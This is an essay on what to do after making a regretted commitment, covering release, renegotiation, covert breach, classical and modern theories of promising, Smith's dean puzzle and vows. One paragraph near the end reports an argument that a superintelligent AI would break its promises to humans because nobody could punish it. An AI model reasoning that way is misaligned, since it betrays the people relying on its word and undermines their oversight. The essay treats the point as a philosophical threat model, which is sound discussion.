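# What to do after making a bad commitment

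## What makes a commitment bad, and what can be done about it

To make a commitment is to undertake to act in a certain way later. People, firms and governments make commitments because others can then plan around them. A tenant, for example, gives up one flat once a landlord has promised her another. In committing, the maker gives up some freedom to choose the best act when the time comes, and occasionally that freedom turns out to matter far more than anyone expected. A bad commitment is one that its maker, knowing what it now knows, wishes it had not made. Such a commitment may still be binding. Moral philosophers, decision theorists, economists and lawyers have all asked what the maker should do next. Their answers differ, partly because they have different kinds of commitment in mind.

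### The basic terms

A promise is a commitment to another person, who gains a claim on it. If Ann promises to drive Ben to the airport on Friday, Ben (the promisee) may hold Ann (the promisor) to it. A promise is more than a statement of intent. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick imagined someone who says he intends to give up alcohol for a year but drinks after a week. At worst, people would laugh at him for inconsistency. If he had pledged to abstain, they would blame him as untrustworthy, because he had deliberately led others to count on him.

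A vow is a solemn commitment made to God, to oneself or to nobody in particular, such as a monk's vow of poverty. A threat is a commitment to do something unwelcome, such as a union's announcement that it will strike if the company cuts pay. *credible commitments*, a text on strategy, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit one who complies. A threat therefore burdens its maker when it fails to sway the opponent, while a promise does so when it succeeds. A published policy is a commitment to whoever relies on it, such as a shop's notice that it refunds any purchase within thirty days.

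Release means that the promisee frees the promisor from the commitment, as when Ben tells Ann that he will take the train. Reneging means failing to keep a commitment without being released from it, as when Ann stays in bed on Friday and Ben misses his flight.

Release works well for Ann and Ben but badly for most other kinds of commitment. The target of a threat would gladly release the threatener, but his consent means nothing, since the threat was made to put pressure on him. A shop's notice is addressed to thousands of people, and no single customer can waive it for the rest. A promisee may also have died. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought a vow to oneself was not binding at all, since whoever can bind can also release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out the replies to him, including the view that nobody, not even the maker, can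 revoke certain vows.

The problem is much older than the theories. Folklorists list the blind promise, made without thought for what it may require, as a distinct motif. In the Gospel of Mark, Herod promises a dancing girl, whom later tradition calls Salome, whatever she asks, and she asks for the head of John the Baptist. Herod is sorry but does it anyway, and the translations in Bible Gateway's *Mark 6:26* agree that he does so because of his oath and the guests who had heard it. In Chaucer's *Franklin's Tale*, Dorigen playfully promises herself to the squire Aurelius if he can rid the coast of Brittany of its rocks. The rocks seem to vanish, and her husband tells her to keep her word, because "Trouthe is the hyeste thing that man may kepe". Ganze (2008), in *My trouthe for to holde—allas, allas!*, points out that *trouthe* had many meanings in Middle English, so readers still argue over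 which he meant. Dorigen had also given her *trouthe* to her husband when she married him. Aurelius, moved by the couple's distress, releases her from her promise.

### Four ways of coming to regret a commitment

For example, a translator promises to translate a book for a client for 4,000, then finds that she must turn down other jobs worth 9,000 to do it. An equally skilled replacement would charge the client 6,000. If the translator keeps her promise, she ends up 5,000 worse off than if she had never made it.

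Nothing in these figures explains how she got into this position, and at least four different stories fit them.

1. She ignored facts that she had. The offers for the other jobs were already in her inbox when she agreed to the book, and she did not look.
2. She took a fair gamble and lost. She knew that about one spring in five brings a rush of well-paid work, judged the book worth having all the same, and the rush came.
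3. Circumstances or preferences changed. Rates for her language pair rose after she agreed, or she lost her taste for long books and now wants short jobs.
4. Something came up that nobody had thought of. A court ruling obliges every firm in her city to have its contracts retranslated, an event to which neither she nor the client had given any probability, high or low, because it had not crossed their minds. Decision theorists call this awareness growth.

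In the first story she clearly made an error, and a client who learns of it has some reason to doubt her judgement next time. In the second it is hard to find a mistake. She regrets the outcome, but she would make the same choice again on the same information.

Older writers drew part of this division. Sidgwick distinguished cases in which circumstances have materially altered since the promise from those in which "only our knowledge of consequences" has altered. Hobbes was stricter. He held that fear that the other side will not perform voids an agreement only if the cause of the fear arises after the agreement, since what did not stop a man from promising should not stop him from performing. If we extend this rule to regret in general, which is further than Hobbes took it, it gives no relief in the first two stories, because the translator had the inbox and the odds in front of her when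 she agreed. It might give relief in the third. The fourth is harder to settle by this rule. The ruling came later, but an unconsidered possibility can also be a fact that was there all along, such as a chapter in a dialect that neither party knew existed, and a test based only on dates would treat the two differently.

Real regrets are usually mixed. *Breaking the right way* (Chennells and Michael, 2022) begins with James, who has agreed to a Saturday walk with his friend Giulia. In one version he wakes up wanting to stay at home with someone he met the night before; in another he wakes to a leaking pipe. Both are changes since the agreement, but most people would probably excuse the pipe sooner than the new acquaintance, so the third story alone covers cases of quite different weight.

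### The possible responses

The translator can keep the promise, ask for release, renegotiate, break the promise openly and compensate the client, break it openly and pay nothing, or break it covertly, for instance by reading its words in a way the client never had in mind. The table compares her position with the one she would be in if she had never promised the book and had taken the other jobs. It compares the client's position with getting the book for 4,000.

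| Response | Translator | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | −5,000 | 0 |
| Ask for release, and get it free | 0 | −2,000 |
| Renegotiate, and buy release for 3,000 | −3,000 | +1,000 |
| Break openly, cover the client's extra cost | −2,000 | 0 |
| Break openly, pay nothing | 0 at once | −2,000 |
| Hand in a rushed draft as if it were the real thing | +1,000, if the draft costs her 3,000 in other jobs | a poor text for 4,000 |

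A person can sometimes keep a promise without doing exactly what its words describe. Riedener and Schwind's *The Point of Promises* argues that the obligation follows the promise's point, which is the reason the promisor conveyed for doing the act for the promisee's sake. Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that Joel can find her at a rally. If she would rather wear a yellow coat that is just as easy to spot, and tells him in good time, she has generally done what she owed. The translator might try the same route by paying the replacement 6,000 herself and passing on the book, which leaves her 2,000 down, as if she had left and compensated the client. Whether that counts as keeping her word depends on what the client wanted, because the substitute has to serve the promise's point at least as well as the original. It very likely does for a pump manual, but not for a novel if he chose her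 for her ear for language.

Chennells and Michael think the "simple view" of asking for release, that one is free if the other person agrees and still committed if not, leaves out most of what happens. Asking can be awkward, and so can refusing, and a friendship can suffer even when the release is freely given. On their account, people consider how firmly the other person expects the act and how much he has staked on it, so James should hesitate longer if Giulia has driven an hour to the park. Even so, asking differs from simply leaving, and children grasp this early. Chennells and Michael describe an experiment by Kachel and colleagues (2019) in which three-year-olds responded differently depending on whether a puppet abandoned a shared game by just stopping, by asking to be let off, or by announcing that it would go.

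If the client releases the translator without asking for anything in return, he is in effect giving her 2,000. He may well do this for an old colleague with a sick child, but less readily for someone who has found better-paid work.

Renegotiation will work here if she pays him to release her. Raising the fee will not, because she would need 9,000 to be no worse off and he can get the book elsewhere for 6,000. He loses nothing if she pays him at least 2,000, and she gains if she pays less than 5,000. The 3,000 difference is the amount saved by having the replacement do the work. Where they settle between the two figures depends on what each can do if the talks fail. If she can walk away after covering his extra cost, she has no reason to offer more than 2,000.

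The best time to agree on how someone can leave a commitment is before they make it. An exit clause sets in advance when a party may leave, or what they owe if they do. *how to not renege prosocially prosocially*, a short essay on everyday undertakings, recommends a trial period in place of an open-ended promise, and a second commitment about how one will break the first. For example, someone who lends a room for a weekly meeting can promise to report any clash at once and help find another room. The essay notes that announcing one may fail is sure to lower one's standing a little, in order to avoid a possible larger loss, so a highly reliable person may do better without it. A lapse with a known remedy may also stop feeling like a lapse, which makes the commitment less motivating.

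*Reneging Prosocially* (2019) gives the fullest practical advice for someone who breaks a promise openly. It recommends telling the other person as soon as possible, because he will otherwise go on spending on a false assumption. It also recommends delaying the break itself, if possible, so that he has time to rearrange his plans; asking for a borrowed item back in a week does less harm than asking for it today. The person breaking the promise should then acknowledge the damage and compensate him for it. She should take his word for the size of his losses, since she is badly placed to measure them, but use her own judgement about the remedy, since offering whatever he asks invites extortion. If the compensation falls short, she should accept the loss of trust without resentment. These are one writer's rules, drawn from experience and untested, though the first hardly needs an experiment.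 If a client has not yet announced a publication date, an early warning means an unpleasant call for her but may save him a good deal.

The duties that remain after someone breaks a commitment are called residual duties, and they can go beyond compensation. Riedener and Schwind compare two people who have broken promises. Melody promised Lynn fidelity and ruined their relationship with a long affair. She owes an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she need not stay celibate after the break-up, since the promise no longer has a point. Nathan promised his children not to smoke and had a few cigarettes at a party. He owes an apology and must also stop again, because his reason for promising is as good as before. A translator who has missed her deadline is usually in Nathan's position, because the client still wants the book.

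Breaking the commitment openly and paying the client nothing saves her 2,000 and moves the loss to the client. Sometimes a promisor has no choice because she has run out of money or strength. *Reneging Prosocially* allows for this as long as she says plainly what she has done and doesn't argue with people who trust her less afterwards.

Covert breach is the only row of the table in which she can end up better off than if she had never promised, because she collects the fee and most of the income from the other jobs too. One form is the false excuse. *Reneging Prosocially* remarks that people claim to be ill more often than they are, and that this partly harms those who really are ill, because others disbelieve them. Another form is literal compliance. In an example of Riedener and Schwind's, Alice tells Brandon she will be outside the pub at eight, and both understand that they will have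 a drink. She arrives at eight and leaves a minute later. What she said was true, but she has wronged him. The translator's rushed draft is a breach of this sort, since she promised "a translation" and it is one. Sidgwick saw the same thing in oaths that people must swear in fixed words to obtain a post. Even fairly conscientious people want the post enough to take the words in "a strained and unnatural sense", and once enough of them have done so, the oath may come to mean something weaker for everyone. Eve's yellow coat also departs from the words, but she tells Joel, and he can still find her.

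### What the figures omit

Going by the table alone, she should hand in the rushed draft or, if she can't, leave and pay nothing. But the table omits two things.

One is trust, because the client will remember and may talk. The translator's reputation, meaning what others infer from her record about how she will act, is worth money to her, and the table shows how much it must be worth to change her choice. Paying the client's extra cost is worth it if that saves her more than 2,000 in future work. Doing the translation herself is worth it only if that preserves at least 3,000 more than withdrawing and compensating the client would. A client who has been let down may also grow warier of every translator, but that damage doesn't reduce this translator's own income, so she has no selfish reason to count it.

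The other is obligation. Free release and uncompensated breach both leave her with 0 and him with −2,000, but he agreed to the loss only in the release. It is dishonourable to break one's word for one's own advantage without a release or an excuse that the promisee would have to accept. On a strict reading, even the compensated exit is dishonourable, since nobody asked the client whether he would take the money instead. Philosophers disagree about whether a promise binds because of the expectations it raises, because of a shared practice, or because people have the power to give others authority over their acts. On the last of these views, it is for the client to decide whether she may send a replacement, even when the payment would leave him no poorer.

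## Moral arguments about whether a foolish promise binds

### Cicero and Aquinas on exceptions

Cicero thought that a decent person should sometimes break a promise. In the first book of *On Duties* (44 BC), he says that nobody need keep a promise that would harm the person it was made to, or that would harm its maker more than it would help that person. For example, a man has agreed to appear in court in support of a friend, but his son falls seriously ill. The man may stay with his son, and if the friend complained of being deserted, the friend would be more at fault. Cicero adds that promises made out of fear, or because of another's fraud, obviously don't bind either.

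As Cicero states it, the rule about harm would free the translator, because keeping her promise costs her 5,000 and saves the client only 2,000. He can hardly have meant that. His example is a sick child, not a better-paid job, and he later praises the general Regulus for going back to captivity and death because he had sworn to.

In the third book, a man gives another a cure for dropsy on condition that he never uses it again. Years later the illness returns, and the giver refuses to let him use the cure. Cicero says the patient should look after his life, because the refusal is inhuman and using the cure does the giver no injury. Another man promises to dance in the Forum in broad daylight in return for an enormous inheritance. Cicero wishes he had not promised, but says that if the man now thinks the dance disgraceful, it is more honourable to break his word and take none of the money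 than to break it and take the money.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, treated vows as promises to God. In a passage of his *Summa Theologica* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says a vow requires deliberation, a purpose of the will and a promise. Words blurted out in a panic may therefore not count as a vow. Even a proper vow can turn out badly, as Jephthah's does in the Book of Judges. He vows that if he wins his war, he will sacrifice whoever comes out of his house to meet him, and his daughter comes out. Aquinas repeats Jerome's verdict that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow and wicked to keep it.

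In less extreme cases, Aquinas leaves the decision to a superior in the Church rather than to the person who regrets the vow. He compares a vow to a law that someone lays down for himself. A law that suits most situations may be harmful or useless in a particular one, or may get in the way of something better, and then someone in authority can make an exception. For a vow, the superior may cancel it (a dispensation) or replace it with another good work (a commutation). The idea has some appeal outside of vows too, since a person who wants to get out of a commitment is a poor judge of whether she should. Ordinary promises have no such official. Aquinas allows two excuses for breaking one, that the act is plainly unlawful or that the circumstances of the people or the business have changed, and neither covers a person who simply misjudged.

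### What the theories imply about regret

How far these exceptions reach depends on why promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the modern explanations into four families: normative power, convention, expectation and joint commitment. Regret alone does not free the promisor under any of them, but they differ on how much her mistake matters and who can release her.

Normative power theorists hold that people can create obligations simply by declaring them, much as an owner can give away a bicycle by saying so. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the promisee as having a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's choice. On this view, the client decides whether the translator may leave, and the translator's regret doesn't change that, just as a seller's regret doesn't undo a sale. Her mistake would presumably matter only if it meant that she hadn't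 really used the power, for instance because she thought she was agreeing to a different book.

In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens (2016) follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that a promise excludes only some considerations from the promisor's decision. Suppose you have promised to go on holiday with a friend. You should not consider a more attractive invitation at all, but you should consider a moderately serious injury. If the injury is enough by itself to justify staying at home, the promise no longer binds and you do your friend no wrong. If the injury is slight and tips the balance only when combined with the better invitation, Owens thinks you might be justified in staying away, all things considered, but would still wrong your friend. On this view, the translator should not consider the better-paid jobs, which are like the invitation.

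Conventionalists hold that promising is a social practice with rules, like baseball. John Rawls's central rule is roughly that whoever says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless certain excusing conditions apply. Someone who chooses to benefit from a just practice and then ignores its rules is free-riding on everyone else. Much therefore depends on the excuses, which Rawls hardly specifies beyond requiring that a promise be voluntary and deliberate. He could accept a practice that gave promisors a day to change their minds. But a practice that excused every regretted promise would be pointless, because people want promises mostly for occasions when the other person would rather not perform. The rules also allow a promisor to be released, normally by the promisee.

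T. M. Scanlon objected that this misidentifies who is wronged. If Ann breaks her promise to drive Ben to the airport, she wrongs Ben, not everyone who makes use of promises. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace replied with a hybrid view, in which Ben trusts Ann because of the practice of promising, and he is the one with a complaint because she betrayed that trust.

Scanlon's theory is the best-known expectation theory. Under his Principle F, in simplified form, A must do an act if A deliberately led B to expect it, knowing that B wanted to be assured of it, and both understood what was going on. This holds unless B consents to A's not doing it or A has some special justification. The conditions do not mention error by A, though a grave error might conceivably count as a special justification.

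Expectation theorists disagree about a translator who realizes her mistake overnight and calls the client in the morning, before he has made any plans. For Scanlon, she would still wrong him by withdrawing, because the loss of the assurance is enough. Judith Jarvis Thomson saw a promise as an invitation to rely on someone. On a view of that kind, the translator wrongs the client only if he actually loses something, so a quick call might free her. If the obligation comes from the expectation, people who break their word so often that nobody expects anything of them owe the least. Expectation theorists have to accept this unattractive consequence or find another ground for the obligation.

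The fourth family is largely the work of Margaret Gilbert. She holds that the promisor and the promisee jointly commit to a plan for the promisor to do something, and that neither can undo this commitment alone. The promisor's regret therefore isn't enough to release her. The view also suggests that Ben may be unable to release Ann on his own if she still wants to drive him, and Gilbert has been willing to accept this in some cases. Most philosophers will see this as a weakness, because they think a promise is partly defined by the promisee's power to cancel it at will.

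The parties may also disagree about whether there was a mistake. Riedener and Schwind describe Rose and Sam, who were both devout Christians when Rose promised to help baptise Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul. Rose then reads Feuerbach and becomes an atheist. She now thinks the promise rested on an error, but Sam could know all of Feuerbach's arguments and still reasonably believe in baptism. Riedener and Schwind conclude that Rose still owes him her help. This seems right, because if a promisor could cancel a promise by becoming convinced that she had been wrong, the promisee would have a claim only as long as the promisor agreed with him.

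### When breaking a promise would do slightly more good

Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its results, treat a promise as one more cause of good and bad effects. They would have the translator do whatever turns out best overall, counting the client's disappointment and any harm to trust in promises generally. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, describes the standard objection, which comes from W. D. Ross. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for B, with every side effect included. Ross thought that under common-sense morality we should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

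Intuitions about 1,001 units of good are hard to trust, so Liberman offers a concrete case. Alyssa and Brendan are strangers on a plane that has been stuck on the tarmac for hours, and Alyssa promises Brendan that she will write a one-star review of the airline. He will never find out whether she does. One more bad review will make no difference to the airline, and Alyssa breaks casual promises so readily that another lapse won't make her any worse. Writing the review would irritate her for a few minutes. Liberman thinks Alyssa still has at least a weak obligation to write it, which an act consequentialist cannot explain.

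She concedes that a committed consequentialist will give up the intuition rather than the theory, as Peter Singer recommends. Others try to explain the intuition away. Alastair Norcross describes John, who has promised his dying grandfather to return a nearly worthless statue to an abandoned temple. On the way, John meets a merchant who will pay a moderate sum for it. Norcross says that John should sell, but that a person with the right attitude to promises would find this hard, and that we mistake our approval of his character for approval of keeping the promise. Liberman doubts that this explanation works in every case, and it doesn't fit Alyssa, who has no such character to approve of. But few people would think much less of Alyssa if she forgot, so the example supports only a very small obligation.

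### The dean's promise

A puzzle that Holly Smith published in 1997 makes it easier to see how much a promise weighs against a difference in how much good each option would do. Lin works through it with numbers in *Promising to Do Wrong*. In the puzzle, Dean Baker has money for one temporary lecturer. History needs the post more than Classics does, but Baker knows that Classics would run a fair search and hire her cousin. She promises the post to Classics.

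Let the post be worth 8 in Classics and 10 in History, where the numbers measure the strength of the moral reasons. If keeping a promise adds 5 and breaking one subtracts 5, then Classics now has 8 + 5 = 13 and History has 10 − 5 = 5, and she should keep her word. If the promise adds and subtracts only 0.5, the figures are 8.5 and 9.5, and she should break it. More generally, let *k* be what keeping adds and *b* what breaking subtracts. She should keep the promise when

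8 + *k* > 10 − *b*, which is the same as *k* + *b* > 2.

The two weights must together exceed the gap between the options. In Ross's example of 1,000 and 1,001 units, the gap is 1, and he claims the weights easily exceed it. The translator faces the same kind of choice. Doing the book herself costs 3,000 more in total than leaving and paying for a replacement, so the promise would have to outweigh that difference.

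Whether Baker should have made the promise is a separate question. Before she promises anything, she can fund Classics (8), fund History (10), promise the post to Classics and fund Classics, or promise it to Classics and fund History. If both weights are 5, the last two options are worth 13 and 5. Her best option is then to promise the post to Classics and keep her word, so she can make it right to favour her cousin merely by promising to. This happens whenever *k* is more than 2, whatever the value of *b*.

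A promise to the less needy department isn't always suspect, because it can bring a benefit that Baker's promise doesn't. In another case, a dean can attract an outstanding chemist only by promising new posts to Chemistry. If her arrival is worth 3, Chemistry's total rises from 8 to 11, which beats the alternative even if the promise itself counts for nothing.

Smith's solution is to count breaking a promise as bad but give no value to keeping one. With *k* = 0 and *b* = 5, Baker should at the outset fund History without promising anything, which is worth 10. If she has already promised, funding Classics is worth 8 and funding History is worth 5, so she should fund Classics. She should not have made the promise but should now keep it, and the outcome is 2 worse than if she had funded History without promising. Many people probably think about their own bad promises this way.

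Smith supports the asymmetry with an example of two donors. Pete pledges $25 and pays it, while Tom refuses to pledge but pays $25 anyway. If nobody relied on the pledge, Pete's conduct seems no better than Tom's. Lin replies that, by the same test, breaking a promise should also count for nothing. In Lin's example, Sandra promises her secretary that she will go to the grocery store on Saturday, but she honestly mixes up the days and goes on Sunday. This hardly affects the secretary, and the world seems no worse for it. The reply has some force, but it depends heavily on Sandra's mistake being innocent. If she had remembered the day and simply not bothered, more people would say that something had gone wrong.

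Earl Conee drops both weights and looks at motives. An act counts for more if it shows virtue and for less if it shows vice. Baker promises the post in order to help her cousin, so making the promise carries the penalty of 5. Promising and then funding Classics is worth 8 − 5 = 3, and promising and then funding History is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Once she has promised, the penalty applies equally to both options, so she should give the post to History. Lin objects with the case of a dean who promises money to the department that needs it most, but only because it will hire his niece. His motive reflects badly on him, but it seems odd that it should weaken the case for sending the money where it is most useful. On Conee's account, a promise also has rather little effect on what one should do after making it, which will trouble anyone who thinks that Classics now has a claim to the post.

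Lin's own proposal uses Joshua Gert's distinction between two kinds of strength a reason can have. Suppose you face a month of headache, and I can cure you by pressing a button. I ought to press it. Now suppose you face two months of headache, and pressing the button will cure you but give me a one-month headache. The net benefit is the same and would justify pressing, but most people would say I don't have to. So a reason's justifying strength, its power to make an act permissible, can exceed its requiring strength, its power to make the alternatives impermissible. Lin holds that a promise raises only the requiring strength. An act is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of each alternative.

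Before the promise, both strengths are 8 for Classics and 10 for History, so Baker must fund History. A promise that adds 5 raises Classics' requiring strength to 13 but leaves its justifying strength at 8. Baker may not fund Classics, because its justifying strength of 8 is less than History's requiring strength of 10. She may not fund History either, because its justifying strength of 10 is less than Classics' requiring strength of 13. Lin welcomes this result because Baker has put herself in a position where whatever she does is wrong. He tentatively suggests that she should then choose the option that falls short by less, which is Classics (by 2, against 3 for History). By this rule, if the promise had added only 3, History would have fallen short by 1 and she should have broken her word. With these figures, she should keep the promise only if it adds more than 4, which is twice the original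 gap between the two departments.

The account has a weakness, which Lin mentions in a note. None of Baker's four original courses of action is permissible when all four are compared, so Lin compares options only within the branch where she has promised or within the branch where she has not. But Smith's puzzle was about choosing between those branches.

Riedener and Schwind think that a promise multiplies a reason the promisor already had to do something for the promisee's sake, rather than adding a fixed amount. This would explain why promising to care for a prisoner's daughter makes much more difference than promising to pass on someone's regards. On their view, Baker should keep her word if the promise increases the 8 by more than a quarter. Their view would also bring back Smith's puzzle, unless they can explain why a promise made for her cousin's benefit has no such effect.

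### Promises to do wrong

Giving the post to Classics is only second best, but other promises are for acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder or robbery. Gilbert holds that even these promises create obligations. On her account, a promissory obligation comes from the joint commitment and not from any moral principle, so it arises whatever the promise is about. She does not conclude that a hired killer should kill, because other considerations defeat his obligation, though the obligation still exists.

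Owens defends a similar position with the example of a man who promises to drive the getaway car in a bank robbery. If he stays at home, some guilt towards his accomplices may be fitting. Owens has a better argument, in which the accomplices notice that the driver is losing his nerve and release him from his promise before the robbery. Owens says the driver ought to be relieved because he has avoided a further wrong, and there would have been no further wrong to avoid if the promise had not bound him.

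The opposing view goes back at least to Hugo Grotius, who held in 1625 that a promise takes its force from the promisor's power over the act, so nobody can bind himself to a wrongful act. Seana Shiffrin argues that the driver's offence is misrepresentation, because he presents himself as taking on an obligation that he cannot take on. Owens answers that this offence is over once the driver has spoken, so it cannot explain why being released from the promise is a relief. Thomson blamed the promisee for accepting a promise that he knows the promisor can keep only by wronging someone. Owens responds with the example of a woman who has promised to lend a book to a friend. A second friend, who needs it more, asks her to lend it to him instead, and she agrees. He knows that she can keep this promise only by letting the first friend down, but it still seems valid.

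These replies are good, but the argument from relief is weaker than Owens suggests. The driver may simply be glad not to quarrel with armed men. Or his habit of keeping his word, which serves him well elsewhere, may make him feel guilty here when he has nothing to feel guilty about.

Riedener and Schwind take a middle position, that someone who shouldn't keep a promise may still owe a substitute if the promise had a good purpose. Suppose Uma promises Theo that she will kill Vincent, who is competing with him for a job, and then both of them realise that killing for a friend is wrong. She has no obligation to kill anyone, but her promise was meant to help Theo find work, which is a good aim, so he can fairly ask her to proofread his application. Ted, by contrast, promises Rachel to take their shared car to the mechanic only so that she won't have to lend it to a neighbour to whom they owe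 the favour. If he thinks better of it, he owes her no substitute, because the purpose was bad. The three positions almost always agree about whether to rob the bank, but they disagree about whether the person who refuses owes the others anything afterwards.

### What the promisor still owes

Owens argues that someone can be fully justified in breaking a promise and still wrong the promisee. If you control a small supply of a life-saving drug, have promised it to nobody and cannot save everyone, you will feel awful about those who die, but you have nothing to be forgiven for. The case is different if you promised the drug to one group and then discover a larger group that it could save. Perhaps you should save the larger group, and then nobody should blame you. But you gave the first group your word, so it makes sense to ask their forgiveness and not just express regret. Similarly, someone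 who cancels lunch to help a friend move house still owes the person they were meeting an explanation and probably a free lunch.

An apology may not be enough, as with Nathan, who had to give up smoking again after his lapse. Riedener and Schwind argue that a further duty can arise even when the promisor was not at fault. Norah promises to return Oscar's book in person by Saturday, because he wants it back, but Helen steals it on Friday. Norah has nothing left to do if Helen takes it straight to Oscar, but if Helen takes it to the mountains and gives it back to Norah on Sunday, Norah must hand it to Oscar then, even though she did not cause the delay.

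The same account implies that a person can sometimes fail to do what she promised without wronging anyone, even if the promisee objects. Suppose Leo promises Karen a model ship for her collection. She then loses all interest in model ships and sells the collection, but still demands the ship so that she can burn it as kindling. Leo may refuse, because the promise has lost its point. A promisor should use this excuse cautiously, since it is easy to persuade oneself that the other person no longer has any real use for what was promised. Rose's case also suggests that the promisee's reasonable view should prevail.

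Owens allows for what he calls a bare wronging, in which breaking a promise wrongs the promisee even though keeping it would have done nobody any good. In the test case, Yuri promises Zora that he will count the blades of grass in his garden, though both know there is no reason to do it. Riedener and Schwind think Yuri owes her nothing and has not even made a real promise, because promising involves presenting yourself as having a reason to do the thing for the other person's sake. Alyssa's airline review is a poor test of this dispute because Brendan wanted the review. On Riedener and Schwind's view, a harmless wish is reason enough, so they could agree with Liberman that she should write it.

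### Vows that allow no excuses

A person who makes a vow often means it to hold whatever happens, and there may be nobody who can release her. Liberman's *On the Rationality of Vow-Making* treats a vow as a resolution without excusing conditions. If you have resolved not to drink for a month, you may accept a glass of champagne from a friend's mother who would be deeply offended by a refusal, but not if you have vowed not to drink. This strictness makes vows useful, but it also makes it hard to see how making one could be rational. For example, Christina, a young Southern Baptist, vows to abstain from sex until she marries. Some years later, after much study, she leaves that church and no longer believes that sex outside marriage is wrong. She must now either break her vow or live by a rule that makes no sense to her.

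Liberman answers that making a vow is rational only if the vow depends, at least implicitly, on a role or identity that one can leave. Christina vowed to abstain for as long as she was a Southern Baptist. Liberman compares this to a law against cycling on the pavement. You can obey it by walking your bicycle or violate it by riding, but you can also move into the road, where the law does not apply. In the same way, a county clerk who swears to uphold the law, and then finds that it requires her to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples against her religious convictions, can keep her oath, break it or resign. Liberman thinks that only somebody prepared to resign should take the oath. She also thinks that some vows are irrational from the start because the danger is so obvious. Jephthah should have realised that a member of his family might be the first to come out of the house.

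This may seem to make vows too easy to escape, but Liberman replies that some roles are harder to leave than others. Someone can quit the Boy Scouts on a whim, but not a marriage or a public office, and an alcoholic should perhaps never give up the identity on which a vow of sobriety depends. It is less clear how finely one may divide the roles. When a married couple agree to give up monogamy, Liberman says that they have entered a different kind of marriage, so they haven't broken their vows. But she wouldn't let a husband claim that he has moved to a slightly less supportive marriage when he fails to defend his wife's cooking. She says the difference is that monogamy is fundamental to the kind of marriage a couple has. That sounds sensible, but the person who decides what is fundamental will often be the one who wants to leave.

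Her account also counts against vows meant to resist a change of heart. Harvey, a devout Christian moving from a small town to a large city, vows to attend church every week even if he loses his faith, hoping that going will help him keep it. Liberman considers this irrational as a vow because it commits him to keep going even when going no longer serves any purpose of his. She allows that making the vow may still be the best thing for him to do if it prevents the change and the change would be bad. But if Harvey loses his faith, he will probably no longer think that losing it was bad.

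## Philosophical arguments about whether breaking one's word can be rational

A person can accept that he morally ought to keep a promise and still ask whether keeping it makes sense for him. The translator who hands in a rushed draft ends up 1,000 better off than if she had never promised the book. If the client never notices, it is hard to say what mistake she has made. Philosophers who take this problem seriously usually assume, for the sake of argument, that a rational person does whatever best serves her own aims, and then ask whether such a person would keep her word.

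### The Foole and the sensible knave

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes has a character called the Foole argue for breaking agreements. The Foole admits that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but he asks whether such injustice might sometimes be reasonable if reason tells each man to pursue his own good. He thinks it might be, especially when the gain would let a man ignore other men's blame and power, as seizing a crown would.

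Hobbes limits his reply to agreements that the other side has already kept, or that some power can force it to keep. He says that an act that can be expected to end in ruin is unreasonable even if by luck it turns out well. He adds that where there is no government, nobody can survive without allies. A group will take in a man who declares that he may deceive those who help him only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably count on that.

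However, a sensible Foole would not declare his view. People also misjudge each other fairly often, and a careful observer may sometimes have good grounds to expect such a mistake. Hobbes's reply works well against habitual treachery by someone who will keep needing allies. It is weaker against a single quiet breach, and weakest against the Foole's own example, in which success removes the need for allies.

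The same example reappears in arguments about artificial intelligence. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, claims that a superintelligent AI would have no practical reason to keep its word because nobody could punish it. Hobbes's point about allies would protect people only if they saw the problem before giving the AI what it needed from them.

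David Hume's "sensible knave", in the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule and follows it, but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". He profits from the practice of promising, so he doesn't want to bring it down, but one more breach will hardly damage it.

Hume admits that he would find it difficult to convince such a man. He says that honest people recoil from the knave's reasoning, and that someone who doesn't has lost a considerable motive to be good. Honest people also enjoy peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction, while knaves tend to give in to one temptation too many and get caught. But a knave who doesn't recoil won't miss the peace of mind, and the warning about getting caught applies to greedy knaves more than to sensible ones. The warning still has some force, because the person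 judging whether an exception is safe stands to gain from making it. The translator would have to judge correctly, each time, that this client can't tell a rushed draft from a good one.

David Velleman replied differently, arguing that an insincere promisor cannot properly make sense of what she is doing. Hinchman reconstructs the argument in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010). Suppose she promises to cooperate while planning to cheat. If she imagines how the other person would see her plan, she imagines him seeing through it, so she should drop it. But if he sees that she has dropped it, he will trust her, and cheating might work after all. She can repeat this reasoning forever. Velleman concludes that sincerity is more intelligible and that reason therefore supports it, though he allows that very large gains or losses could outweigh this.

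Hinchman answers that the swindler doesn't have to consider her plan from the victim's point of view. She can imagine explaining it to an accomplice, who would understand it at once and have no reason to interfere. This seems right, since real swindlers recruit partners.

### Regulus and the claim that dishonour never pays

In the third book of *On Duties*, Cicero argues that nothing dishonourable is ever truly useful, so a person can't benefit from dishonourably breaking their word. His main example is Regulus, a Roman general whom the Carthaginians captured in the First Punic War. They sent him to Rome to arrange an exchange of prisoners after he swore to come back if the Senate refused. He advised the Senate to refuse, because the Carthaginian prisoners were young and capable officers and he was old. Then he returned to Carthage, where, in Cicero's version, his captors kept him awake until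 he died. Many historians doubt the story, partly because the Greek historian Polybius describes the war at length and never mentions it.

Cicero argues that Regulus would only have seemed to benefit from staying at home with his wife and children and keeping his rank. Honourable conduct, he says, is either the only real good or so great a good that almost nothing else matters in comparison, so a perjurer at home is worse off than an honest man under torture. Cicero bases his argument on good faith itself. He does not appeal to divine punishment, because he thinks philosophers agree that the gods do not get angry.

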